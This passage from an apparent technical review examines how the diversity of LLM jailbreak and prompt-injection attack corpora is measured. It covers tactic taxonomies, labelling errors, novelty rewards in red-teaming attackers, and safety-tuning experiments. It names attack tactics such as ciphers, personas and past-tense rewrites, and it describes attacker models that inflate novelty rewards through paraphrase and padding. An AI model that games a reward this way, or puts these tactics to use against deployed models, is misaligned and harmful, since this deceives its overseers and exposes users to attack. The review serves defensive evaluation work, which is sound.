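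Broad categories can also turn small differences into large percentages. According to the paper's summary, AutoPI's class-level coverage against Haiku 5.5 was 25% to 400% higher than the other adaptive attackers' coverage. AutoPI covered five classes, while the others covered four, two and one, and each attacker had between four and six successes.

The choice of axis affects measured coverage as much as the level of detail does. He and colleagues describe ASPIRE's coverage as nearly complete because its successful attacks reached all 27 environments and 60 of the 61 tools that agents use to read data. The same attacks reached only 52 (58%) of the 90 tools that agents use to change something, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The 58% figure is more informative for developers who care most about what an attack can cause.

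Publishing the full list, the counts at every level and the number of successes behind them would partly solve these problems. Readers could then compare corpora at the same level and see how much evidence supports each percentage. Percentages from different taxonomies still cannot be compared, because the lists range from Tava's seven families to the 397 tactics that Song and colleagues used.

### Errors in the labels

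For large corpora, a language model usually decides which units each prompt belongs to. Coverage is especially sensitive to false labels because a single false label is enough to mark a technique as covered. Suppose no injection in a corpus uses a certain technique, but the labelling model wrongly detects it in 1% of texts. Among 400 successful injections, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%, though these labels would barely change the entropy.

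Damianakis and Psounis reduced this risk by having Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection three times. In each call, the model saw only the text and the list of definitions, not the attacker's name or the sub-technique the generator was supposed to use. It had to quote the text as evidence for every label. They counted a label if at least two of the three calls gave it, but required all three in the Haiku test.

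If the calls make independent mistakes, the vote cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, and the chance of at least one false technique among 400 injections falls from 98% to 11%. But three calls to one model are likely to share some mistakes, which voting cannot remove.

The calls agreed well with one another. When two calls labeled the same text, both gave, on average, 96% of the class labels that either gave, 90% of the technique labels and 84% of the sub-technique labels. To measure accuracy as well, the researchers built a reference set from 64 texts. For sub-techniques, 89% of a single call's labels were correct, and they included 87% of the labels in the reference set.

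That test had weaknesses. One of the two researchers settled 120 labels that trial calls had disagreed on, without knowing which call had given which answer. Labels the trial calls agreed on seem to have gone into the reference unchecked, so the test would not reveal a mistake that all the calls made.

Missing labels can also bias a comparison. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, which left some injections with too few labels to be counted. On AgentDojo with the Qwen model, this removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's but almost none of AutoPI's. Comparing equal numbers of successes corrects for how many were lost, but not for any unusual techniques among the lost injections.

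A simple safeguard is to have a person read every example labeled with a technique that appears only once or twice. In these cases, one wrong label changes the result, and even a large corpus has few of them.

### Prompts that combine tactics

A prompt that is framed as a quiz inside a fictional story and also claims authority can receive three tactic labels. Attackers that combine many tactics therefore cover more of them in a small sample.

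This reversed the ranking on IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's injections carried 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's 1.6, so eight AutoPI injections had about 13 labels in total, too few to match PIMiner's count even if none repeated. PIMiner also led AutoPI on AgentDojo in samples of eight, by 14.3 to 10.1, but AutoPI led in samples of 60 or more successes.

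Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared the sets of techniques in pairs of successful injections, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (techniques in both injections / techniques in either)

If one injection combines fiction with a quiz and another combines fiction with translation, they have one technique in common out of three in total, so the distance between them is 2/3. On AgentDojo, the average distance was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for CtH.

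This measure has the opposite bias, because injections with fewer labels are less likely to share one. The bias may be small. If injections drew their labels uniformly at random from 34 techniques, the average distance would be 0.97 with one label each and 0.91 with five. Real attackers favour some techniques, which could make the bias larger, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between AutoPI and CtH, which is much too wide.

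Covering every technique separately also leaves most combinations untested. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 sets of three. In the researchers' earlier work on the taxonomy, the typical hand-collected template combined three techniques from two classes. AutoPI targets only one sub-technique at a time, so it may miss attacks that work only when techniques are combined.

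### Corpora generated from the taxonomy that scores them

A generator that works through a taxonomy tends to cover that taxonomy well. In the extreme case, a developer could ask a model for one prompt per technique, label each prompt with the technique requested, and report 100% coverage without reading any of the prompts.

Measuring coverage by the labels requested from the generator would be misleading, as AutoPI's results show. Damianakis and Psounis examined 132 scenarios that AutoPI broke on its first pass through the taxonomy. The successful injection matched the requested sub-technique in 73% of cases, the requested technique in 78% and the requested class in 85%. Some mismatches may be labelling mistakes, but the generator probably often wrote something other than what was requested. The same mismatch can occur in any grid that assigns prompts to cells in advance, as Rainbow Teaming's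 does.

Labelling the finished text, as Damianakis and Psounis did, deals with this form of circularity, but the taxonomy still determines what counts as a difference. Two injections may count as different techniques in PIAtlas even if they have much the same effect on a model, and AutoPI would get credit for both. An attacker whose injections differed in real ways that PIAtlas has no categories for would get no credit for those differences.

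To check diversity without using the taxonomy, the researchers masked the goal in each injection and compared embeddings. With 98 successes each, AutoPI scored slightly higher than PIMiner on mean distance (0.47 to 0.45) under one embedding model and tied with it on the Vendi score, at 9.7. Under a second model, PIMiner scored higher on both measures. AutoPI led under both models only after the researchers removed the scenarios that the template breaks.

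Length may explain part of that lead. AutoPI's first-pass injections had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for CtH. Tava found that longer prompts lie closer together in embedding space.

A stronger check would label every attacker's successes with a taxonomy that none of them had used. Damianakis and Psounis leave other taxonomies to future work. Until that is done, AutoPI's 31 techniques are good evidence that it follows its list well, but weaker evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

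### Tactics missing from the list

A corpus can cover a whole taxonomy and still lack a tactic that nobody has listed. Its coverage can also fall as the taxonomy grows, even if the corpus doesn't change. If researchers added ten new techniques to PIAtlas and AutoPI's successes used none of them, AutoPI's coverage would drop from 91% to 70%.

Comparing several attackers shows which listed techniques each one missed. Between them, the three other attackers succeeded with three techniques, including emotional appeal, that never appeared among AutoPI's successes. The comparison works only for techniques on the list.

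Finding unlisted tactics requires letting labellers answer "none of these" and having someone read the prompts that get this answer. If labellers must choose from the list, they will label a new tactic as the most similar listed one, and it will go unnoticed. Learned dictionaries can help, because RETA's and PIPETTE's scores identify attacks that known components explain poorly. A prompt that combines a familiar tactic with a new one is harder to catch, because the labeller can choose the familiar tactic instead of "none of these".

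## How a corpus scores as diverse when only its wording changes

A fixed list of tactics can miss new ones, but word-overlap and embedding scores can rise even when a corpus contains no new tactics. This problem gets worse when developers use the scores as training rewards, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward most easily.

### Diversity scores as rewards

Curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards an attacker for novelty as well as for success. It compares each new prompt x with H, the prompts that the attacker has already written. Zhao and colleagues and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) both describe its two novelty terms, which have roughly this form:

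word novelty = −(average BLEU of x against H, over several n-gram lengths)

embedding novelty = −(average cosine similarity between x and every prompt in H)

Newer attackers still use both. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares each new attack with a pool of earlier successful ones and turns a similarity s into a penalty of e^(ks) − 1, with k = ln(11/6). Before weighting, the penalty is 0.35 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 for a similarity of 1. The printed formulas probably contain a sign error. They define s as the negative of the similarity and then subtract the penalty, so an exact copy would gain 0.45, even though the stated aim is to punish repetition.

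An attacker can easily increase word novelty by rewording a prompt, because BLEU does not detect repeated meaning. Suppose an attacker has sent the film guide "Write a quiz whose answer key gives the ending" and now tries "Draft a test whose solutions reveal how it finishes". The two requests share no two-word sequence, so the second gets the full reward for n-grams of two or more words, even though its intent and tactic are the same.

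CRT's output shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues print ten CRT attacks on their main target, a version of GPT-2. Eight are questions that begin with "Are" or "Were", and most of these insinuate something bad about a group. Several of the ten contain run-together words or long hyphenated strings, which create new word sequences without a new tactic. Ten selected examples are weak evidence about a run that produced 512,000 prompts, but they show the kind of variation that can score well under the reward.

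### Why an average over the history rewards repetition

Embedding novelty has a different weakness. As the history grows, each new prompt changes the average less and less, so an attacker that finds one unusual prompt can keep repeating it.

Suppose the history holds 10,000 ordinary prompts. A new ordinary prompt has an average similarity of 0.4 to them, and one outlier has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. After the attacker has written the outlier 100 times, the outlier's average similarity to the history is

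(10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1) / 10,100 ≈ 0.11

so the next copy still earns far more than a new ordinary prompt would. The attacker would have to write about 3,300 copies before the two earned the same.

Zhao and colleagues averaged similarity over the 16 nearest prompts in the history instead of the whole history. Once the history contains 16 copies of the outlier, a new copy's nearest neighbours are all identical to it, so its average similarity is 1 and it earns the lowest possible reward.

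They tested this change by training their attacker, DiveR-CT, with different numbers of neighbours. All the versions below had success rates of 68% to 69%. In every column, higher values mean more variety. The Vendi scores appear to be fractions of the sample size.

| Prompts in the comparison | Mean distance | 1 − self-BLEU | Vendi, words | Vendi, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.411 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.117 |
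| 16 nearest | 0.391 | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.123 |
| Nearest only | 0.388 | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.113 |

Rewarding the average over the whole history gave the highest mean distance, the score most similar to that reward, but the other three scores were lower than with the 16-neighbour version. The attacker may have raised mean distance while reducing variety, but the evidence is not firm because the two versions' margins of error overlap in every column.

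### Three corpora of twelve prompts

The scores can mislead even if nobody trains on them. Consider three corpora with 12 prompts each:

- Corpus A has 4 intents and 1 tactic, with 3 wordings of each request.
- Corpus B has 12 intents and 1 tactic.
- Corpus C has 4 intents, each with the same 3 tactics.

Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. Song and colleagues measured average similarities for persuasion techniques, which can be used to estimate the mean distance between prompts in each corpus. With the Qwen embedding model, the average similarity was 0.705 for pairs with the same intent and tactic, 0.607 for pairs with only the same intent, and 0.392 for pairs with only the same tactic.

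In corpus A, each intent has 3 prompts and therefore 3 pairs, which makes 12 pairs with the same intent and tactic. The other 54 pairs share only the tactic:

A = 1 − (12 × 0.705 + 54 × 0.392) / 66 ≈ 0.55

In corpus B, all 66 pairs share only the tactic:

B = 1 − 0.392 ≈ 0.61

In corpus C, 12 pairs share only the intent, 18 share only the tactic, and 36 share neither. Song and colleagues give no similarity for that last type, so call it s:

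C = 1 − (12 × 0.607 + 18 × 0.392 + 36 × s) / 66

A reasonable upper limit for s is 0.392, which applies if changing the tactic makes no further difference once the intent has changed. If changing the tactic always lowers similarity by the same amount, 0.705 − 0.607 = 0.098, then s is at its lower limit of 0.392 − 0.098 = 0.294. These limits put C between 0.57 and 0.62.

The table adds the same calculation for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the coverage of a list of six tactics.

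| Corpus | Mean distance, Qwen | Mean distance, OpenAI | Tactics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewording | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1 of 6 |
| B: more intents | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 of 6 |
| C: more tactics | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 3 of 6 |

Corpus C has three times as many tactics as B, but with the Qwen model its mean distance is higher than B's only if s is below about 0.32. Corpus A's mean distance is not much lower, even though the corpus contains four requests in three versions each.

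### Sources of false diversity

Paraphrasing prompts is the simplest way to raise a corpus's diversity score without adding a tactic. If corpus A contained exact copies instead of rewordings, its mean distance would be 0.50, so paraphrasing alone adds about 0.05. Paraphrasing can affect self-BLEU much more, as the two quiz requests show.

Adding irrelevant text also raises a corpus's diversity score. If an attacker repeats a ten-word prompt but adds ten new, unrelated words each time, the BLEU-4 of one version against another falls from 1 to about 0.46. The embeddings would probably move apart too, since they reflect the whole text. Beutel and colleagues penalised length for this reason, while Zhao and colleagues capped each attack at 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for padding.

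Changing the topic adds variety in intent, which developers may want. The higher score reflects false diversity only when someone takes it as evidence of more tactics, as a reader might with corpus B. Song and colleagues point out that some attack methods, including CRT and DiveR-CT, select what to attack during the search, so their diversity scores combine variety in topic with variety in tactics.

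The success classifier can also affect which topics the attacks cover. DiveR-CT began to produce cybersecurity attacks when Zhao and colleagues switched from a toxicity classifier to Llama Guard 2, a safeguard model that covers more kinds of harm. A diversity score could rise after such a switch even if the tactics stayed the same.

Failed and off-target prompts inflate scores too, since a prompt that does not have to work can contain almost anything. Off-target prompts are harder to notice because they may succeed at something else. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the untrained and trained generators both had a success rate of zero on some goals, because an earlier step had changed the details of those goals when writing the generator's instructions. An embedding score would count the resulting prompts as varied, although none tested the intended behaviour.

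### Giving credit only to attacks that work

The direct remedy for failed prompts is success gating, which means giving a diversity reward only to attacks that succeed. Song and colleagues have a judge model rate the target's final reply from 0 to 1 on three qualities: whether it matches the original intent (a), how far it complies with the harmful request (c), and how detailed it is (d). They combine the ratings as

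effectiveness = a × (c + d) / 2

An attack receives diversity reward only if its effectiveness exceeds a threshold and its format is correct. If an attacker asks the film guide for the ending of one film and gets a full account of a different film, then a is 0 and so is the effectiveness, however detailed the account is. The threshold therefore excludes off-target attacks as well as failed ones, provided the judge rates a correctly. Tan and colleagues handle off-target attacks with a separate reward, which an attack earns only if a judge model finds that its core meaning and goal match those of the original request.

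DiveR-CT uses a constraint instead of a gate. CRT adds the classifier's harmfulness score to its reward, so an attack that scores 0.96 earns more than one that scores 0.83. Zhao and colleagues consider such attacks equally useful and want only to keep the average score above a chosen level, such as 0.7. If p is the harmfulness score of the target's reply, the attacker's reward is

novelty + λ × (p − 0.7)

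plus a similar term that limits gibberish. The weight λ is not fixed. It rises while the average score is below 0.7 and falls once the average is above it, so the attacker can concentrate on novelty whenever its attacks are working well enough. In practice the average swung back and forth across the limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these swings helped, because they let the attacker leave a group of similar attacks and look for new ones.

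DiveR-CT scored higher than CRT on all four main diversity measures at similar success rates. The nearest-neighbour reward seems to explain part of the gain. At success rates between 44% and 49%, the mean distance was 0.355 for CRT, 0.387 for CRT with the nearest-neighbour reward and 0.402 for DiveR-CT. The constraint on harmfulness may account for much of the remaining gap. Treating gibberish as a constraint instead of a reward made only a slight difference.

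The constraint applies to the average, so an individual attack can fail and still earn the full novelty reward. At the 0.7 setting, about 31% of DiveR-CT's attacks failed. Zhao and colleagues excluded these failures from their main diversity scores, but the failures were still part of training.

A gate and a constraint both depend on the judge's accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues tested attackers against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the classifier used as the judge gave several plain refusals harmfulness scores between 64% and 83%. The threshold for success was 50%, so the refusals counted as successful attacks. Such mistakes let failed prompts through the gate.

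Even a perfect judge would not remove the other sources of false diversity. A successful attack still works after the attacker swaps a few synonyms or adds an unrelated sentence, so the new version passes the gate and receives a novelty reward.

### Rewarding new tactics directly

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) is designed to avoid counting rewording as diversity. It rewards attacks for what they do instead of how far their text is from earlier text, which it calls goal-driven diversity. It places attacks on a grid of 14 risk categories and a set of attack styles, trains several specialised attackers, and rewards them for producing particular combinations of category and style. It also stores attacks from training by grid cell so that common combinations do not displace rare ones.

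Under this design, a paraphrase or a padded copy stays in the same cell and adds no coverage. A change of topic moves the attack to another risk category, but the grid still shows that its style is unchanged. The paper reports 27.63% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods. The attackers were trained to fill the same kind of grid, so this result shows that the reward worked, but not that the attacks would look more varied under another taxonomy.

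QDRT's list of styles includes slang, and rewriting a request in slang is arguably a change of wording. A generator can therefore still gain a cell by changing the wording if the list defines that change as a style.

Counting filled cells without checking which rows and columns they fall in can again hide the difference between variety in topic and variety in tactic. If every intent in the three-corpus example had its own row, corpora B and C would each fill 12 cells, though B would cover one tactic and C three.

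Song and colleagues reward rare tactics without using a grid. A judge model labels the tactics in each message of an attack. If pₖ is tactic k's share of the labels in one attack, and qₖ is the average share of that tactic among the successful attacks on the same request, the reward is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The first part is high for attacks that use tactics that are rare among the other attacks. The second part lowers the reward for an attack that uses many tactics at once.

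Suppose fiction makes up 75% of the tactic labels in the group and quizzes make up 25%. A successful attack that uses only fiction scores 0.29, and one that uses only a quiz scores 1.39. Rewording the fiction doesn't change the score. But adding a quiz can raise it, even if the quiz doesn't help the attack succeed, because the gate only checks whether the whole attack worked. A successful five-message attack with four fictional messages and one quiz scores 0.36, slightly more than fiction alone.

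The attacker could also reuse one template for each tactic, such as the same researcher persona with a different request filled in. Song and colleagues combine the tactic reward with distances between embeddings with the intent removed, which also rewards the attacker for varying the template.

### Why a taxonomy-driven method scored near zero

A published ranking shows how hard these scores can be to interpret. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a shared framework for running 37 attack methods and compared how diverse the methods' prompts were when attacking GPT-5.2. They define diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance between the embeddings of successful prompts. The attacks tried to make the model comply with requests from HarmBench. The reported success rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests there were 200 requests. The last column is based on that assumption.

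| Method | Diversity | Success rate | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% | 198 |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% | 151 |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% | 77 |
| HADES | 0.604 | 0.0% | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% | 4 |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% | 195 |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% | 29 |
| CS-DJ | Below 0.001 | 15.0% | 30 |
| JOOD | Below 0.001 | 65.0% | 130 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Below 0.001 | 0.5% | 1 |

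Rainbow Teaming is near the bottom, although its designers built it to fill a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Wang and colleagues say that it produced almost identical prompts for different requests. Its success rate suggests a simpler explanation, because a single success leaves no pair to compare. The formula then divides zero by zero, which software often reports as 0. Against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it succeeded on 73.5% of requests, or about 147 of 200, which would have been enough for a meaningful score.

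HADES complicates this explanation because it had no successes on GPT-5.2 but a diversity of 0.604, which the formula cannot produce. The calculation may have included failed prompts, at least for some methods. If it included them for Rainbow Teaming, that method's prompts really were nearly identical, perhaps because the framework's version reuses one prompt for many requests. The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

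CS-DJ and JOOD probably score near zero for another reason. Both attack through images, so the text may stay the same while the image changes. Attacks with the same text would then be identical under a score computed only from text embeddings.

The higher scores are also weak evidence of varied tactics. If each successful prompt pursues a different request, every pair differs in intent, as in corpus B. Song and colleagues found an average distance of 0.61 between prompts that used the same persuasion technique for different requests. They used text-embedding-3-large, which Wang and colleagues also list as their embedding model. A method that used a single technique throughout might therefore score about 0.61, which is above AutoDAN's score and well within what Wang and colleagues call moderate diversity. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is approximate.

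This may also be why methods that disguise the request score so low. CipherChat encodes its requests, and the embeddings of its prompts may reflect the shared instructions around the code more than the hidden topic. Methods that use ordinary language leave the topic visible, so varied topics raise their scores. The ranking may partly reflect how well an embedding model captures each attack's topic.

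### Varying one layer at a time

Before relying on a diversity score, developers can test what affects it by making small corpora that differ in only one respect, scoring them all, and seeing which differences change the score. This doesn't require a trained attacker, and harmless requests, such as requests for film spoilers, are enough.

| Test corpus | What varies | What a good tactic score should do |
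|---|---|---|
| Copies of one prompt | Nothing | Stay at its minimum |
| Paraphrases of that prompt | Wording | Barely rise |
| Copies with unrelated text added | Filler | Barely rise |
| Different requests with one tactic | Intent | Barely rise |
| One request with different tactics | Tactic | Rise clearly |

The corpora should have the same number of prompts and, except in the one with filler, similar prompt lengths. A person should read them to confirm that the paraphrases keep the original tactic and that the new tactics are different, because a model asked for a new tactic may only reword the old one. Repeating the check with several starting prompts shows whether the result depends on which prompt was used.

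Song and colleagues' averages already cover part of this check for raw embedding distance. By the table's standard, that distance fails as a measure of tactics, because changing the intent affects it about three times as much as changing the tactic.

A further step is to add tactics gradually, since a score may separate one tactic from two but not four from eight. If a large corpus has one intent and t equally common tactics, about 1/t of its pairs share a tactic. With the Qwen model, pairs with the same intent are 0.295 apart on average if they share a tactic and 0.393 apart if they do not, which gives

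mean distance ≈ 0.393 − 0.098/t

Going from one tactic to two raises the score by 0.049, from 0.295 to 0.344, but going from four to eight raises it by only 0.012. Small changes in wording could easily hide a difference that small.

Developers can test a success gate in the same way by adding prompts that fail or that pursue the wrong goal. If the gate works, the score should stay the same however unusual those prompts are.

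Passing the check makes a score safer to use as a reward but does not guarantee that it will stay reliable. The test corpora contain only the tricks their makers thought of, and the attacker may learn others during training. Developers also need to read samples from the trained attacker and evaluate its tactics with a score that was not used in the reward.

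## Training tests on refusals and safeguard classifiers

A diversity score helps developers choose training data only if corpora that score higher also produce more robust models. Researchers can check this by training models on corpora with different scores and attacking those models. Several studies have trained models or safeguard classifiers on more and less varied data, and most found that the more varied data worked better. But these studies usually changed other things along with variety, and none tested how well a diversity score predicts robustness.

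### What to hold fixed and what to measure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training on varied tactics makes the film guide better at keeping endings secret. She trains one copy on fictional framings and another on a mix of fiction, quizzes and translation. If the mixed corpus is larger, the second copy may do better because it saw more attacks. If it covers more films, any improvement may come from the variety of intents rather than tactics.

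The attacks in both corpora should also succeed about equally often before training. Training the guide on attacks it already refuses improves it little, so a corpus with more successful attacks could give better results without containing more tactics.

The training recipe also has to match, including the starting model, the number of training steps, the answers paired with the attacks, and the harmless examples mixed in. Even the harmless examples can affect safety. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary questions and answers and found that this could remove their safeguards, whether people or models had written the answers. They measured how varied those answers were with self-BLEU and cosine distance, but the data contained no attacks, so their results don't show whether varied attacks help.

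After training, the developer needs to test both copies against an adaptive attack and against a tactic held out of both corpora, such as an invented persona. She also has to count refusals of harmless requests, because a guide that refuses every question about films would never reveal an ending and would have a perfect ASR of 0%.

Results vary between training runs, so each corpus needs several runs. The same conditions apply to agents, such as those that RETA and PIPETTE train.

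### Why two corpora cannot validate a score

A test with two corpora can show that one of them trains a more robust model, but it provides very little evidence about which diversity score to trust. A score unrelated to robustness still has a 50% chance of ranking the better corpus higher. With nine independent scores of this kind, the chance that at least one gets the order right is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%.

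More corpora make a lucky match less likely. A useless score puts n corpora in the right order with probability 1/n!, which is 1/6 for three corpora and 1/120 for five. Even a good score will put some corpora in the wrong order, so it is more practical to compute the rank correlation between score and robustness, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation must reach about 0.89 with 6 corpora, 0.65 with 10 and 0.45 with 20.

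Some of the corpora should also combine many tactics with repetitive wording, and others few tactics with varied wording. If corpora with more tactics always have more varied wording, a word-overlap score and a count of tactics will predict robustness equally well, and the test can't show which is the better predictor.

### Results from 2024

Three earlier projects suggested that diverse attacks could be useful training data. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on prompts from Rainbow Teaming, paired with refusals. The tuned model resisted almost all the prompts from other runs of the same method. When they ran the search again on the tuned model, they still found successful attacks for a sizeable share of the cells. They did not train on a less varied corpus of the same size, so their result shows that training on these attacks helps, but not how much of the benefit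 comes from their variety.

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* compared several attack generators, including its own, which used a generative flow network (GFlowNet). A GFlowNet learns to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best one. Models trained on the GFlowNet's attacks also resisted attacks from the other generators, but models trained on the other generators' attacks were less protected against the GFlowNet's. The paper measured diversity by mean cosine distance, but the generators also differed in how often their attacks succeeded, and there were too few generators to test whether the diversity score predicts how well training protects a model.

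Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, tried adversarial training with a narrower attack. They trained a model on a pool of attack strings that they kept re-optimizing as the model learned. The model became very resistant to such strings but improved least against attacks that looked different, such as persuasive prompts written by another language model. They suggested that general robustness might require training on several kinds of attack, but did not test this.

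Later researchers have begun to vary tactics while keeping the requests the same, which none of these projects did. Some also let the attacker keep learning throughout training and evaluate the defended model with a judge they did not use in training.

### TRIDENT: same requests, different tactics

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating the effect of tactics. They had a language model invent personas in 14 harm categories and write harmful requests in each persona's voice. They then rewrote the requests in six ways: using ciphers, embedding them in code, translating them into less common languages, changing them to the past tense, framing them with a persona, and applying ReNeLLM, a package of rewriting techniques. GPT-4o-mini wrote a safe answer for each prompt.

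For the tactic test, Wu and colleagues made three corpora from the same requests. One used only the past tense, another used only ReNeLLM, and the third used all six methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each corpus and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o-mini rated the reply's harm 5 out of 5. The table shows the ASR on seven test sets.

| Test set | No safety tuning | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
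|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, put in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Average | 37% | 24% | 20% | 10% |

The gap is largest on the persona test, but that comparison is also the least fair, because the third model had trained on personas and the two single-method models had not. The result does show how little training on one tactic can transfer to another. Past-tense training left the model slightly more vulnerable to personas than no safety tuning did.

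The past-tense result is harder to explain by familiarity. The model trained only on past-tense attacks had an ASR of 12%, while the model trained on six methods, including past tense, had 3%. Something about the mixed corpus therefore helped even with a tactic that both models had trained on.

DAN and JailbreakV, two published jailbreak collections, are closer to tests of unfamiliar attacks, although some of their prompts may use tactics from the mix. The mixed corpus still did best on them, but its lead over ReNeLLM was only five or six percentage points. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned another model, Gemma-7B, on TRIDENT's mixed corpus and on WildBreak, an existing corpus with many tactics. On the persona test, the model had an ASR of 31% after training on TRIDENT and 71% after training on WildBreak. On JailbreakV, the figures were 24% and 26%.

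The main weakness of the tactic test is that the corpora differ in attack success as well as in number of tactics. A rewritten prompt entered the mixed corpus only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the other two corpora. When they ran attacks of each type against the chat version of that model, the past-tense prompts succeeded 8% of the time, ReNeLLM's 9% and the mixed prompts 31%. The mixed corpus may have trained a more robust model because it had more tactics, stronger attacks, or both.

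Wu and colleagues report no diversity score for these three corpora. They describe the wording as equally varied because the requests are the same, but ciphers and translations also change the wording. Using the same requests does hold intent constant, unlike in most other comparisons.

### Varied wording and varied intents in TRIDENT

Wu and colleagues also tested whether varied wording helps, this time without any jailbreak tactics. They made two less varied versions of their corpus, one by having a language model rewrite the requests in simpler vocabulary and the other by selecting requests with high self-BLEU. Each version had 3,000 examples, as did the original. After training, the ASR averaged over seven test sets was 19% for each of the less varied versions and 12% for the original.

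This is evidence, though not conclusive, that wording matters for training even though changing it adds no tactic. Requests with high self-BLEU probably also resemble each other in topic, so the second version may have had less varied intents. The simplified version avoids this problem, but the rewriting may have made some requests vaguer or easier to refuse. Wu and colleagues used self-BLEU to select the data and did not compare its values with the ASR across a range of corpora.

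To test the effect of varied intents, they trained one model on requests from two harm categories and another on requests from all 14. The narrower model did somewhat better on the two categories it was trained on and worse on the others. Developers who know which harms matter most may therefore prefer a less varied corpus, even though the model may do worse on other harms.

None of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests. Wu and colleagues counted refusals only on red-teaming prompts, where refusing is usually right. They also found that the tuned models gave more helpful answers to ordinary instructions than the untuned model, which often repeated the question or answered off topic. A model could meet that low standard and still refuse many harmless questions that sound dangerous.

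### A rough check of three scores

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 3,000 examples from each of six existing corpora. They reported variety statistics for each corpus and the ASR after training but did not correlate the two. Their tables contain enough data to check roughly for a correlation.

The table below shows self-BLEU, the entropy of intents across 100 categories, and the effective number of tactics, which was calculated for this report from the frequencies of ten common tactics. The last column shows the average ASR across HarmBench, XSTest, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and SC-Safety.

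| Training corpus | Self-BLEU | Intent entropy | Effective tactics | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBreak | 0.05 | 5.49 | 8.9 | 9% |
| AART | 0.13 | 5.19 | 7.7 | 10% |
| AttaQ | 0.08 | 5.08 | 7.1 | 12% |
| SAFE-RLHF | 0.06 | 5.25 | 6.7 | 15% |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 5.56 | 8.4 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.04 | 5.51 | 6.7 | 28% |

The rank correlation between variety and robustness (lower ASR) is about −0.6 when variety is measured by self-BLEU, −0.5 by intent entropy and 0.6 by the effective number of tactics. AART has the most repetitive wording of the six datasets, but the model trained on it was the second most robust. HH-RLHF ties for the most varied wording, and the model trained on it was the least robust.

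One would expect this pattern if tactics mattered more than wording or topic, but six corpora are too few to establish that, since all three correlations fall well short of the 0.89 needed. HH-RLHF and SAFE-RLHF also came with their own answers, while Wu and colleagues generated new ones for the other four corpora, which had none. This difference may explain part of the poor results for HH-RLHF and SAFE-RLHF. Without those two, the correlations keep the same signs but shrink to −0.4, −0.2 and 0.4, and four corpora provide very little evidence.

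The negative correlation for self-BLEU also seems to conflict with TRIDENT's wording test, in which less varied wording led to worse robustness. Both results could be true if more varied wording helps when everything else is equal, but differences in tactics, answers and attack strength outweigh its effect across corpora from different sources. Self-BLEU could then be useful for improving one corpus but a poor guide to choosing between several.

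### More varied replies to the same prompts

Variety can also come from the target's replies. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the harmful prompts fixed and looked for different unsafe replies to each one. A safety-tuned model may refuse nearly every time but comply on a few attempts, and those replies can differ considerably.

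Hajra and colleagues' method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), starts by sampling 1,024 short beginnings of a reply. It keeps a smaller set to which the model assigns high probability and whose embeddings are far apart, extends them, and repeats this until 64 full replies remain. They compared it with ordinary independent sampling and with diverse beam search, which penalizes parallel drafts for choosing the same words.

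They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, using the unsafe replies from each method as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. To test the training, they sampled 64 replies per prompt and counted an attack as successful if any reply was unsafe. The table combines these results with two diversity scores for the unsafe replies, which Hajra and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B with AdvBench prompts.

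| Source of unsafe replies | Self-BLEU (n = 4) | Mean cosine distance | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 0.39 | 0.24 | 41% |
| Independent sampling | 0.19 | 0.31 | 36% |
| PDPS | 0.12 | 0.47 | 24% |

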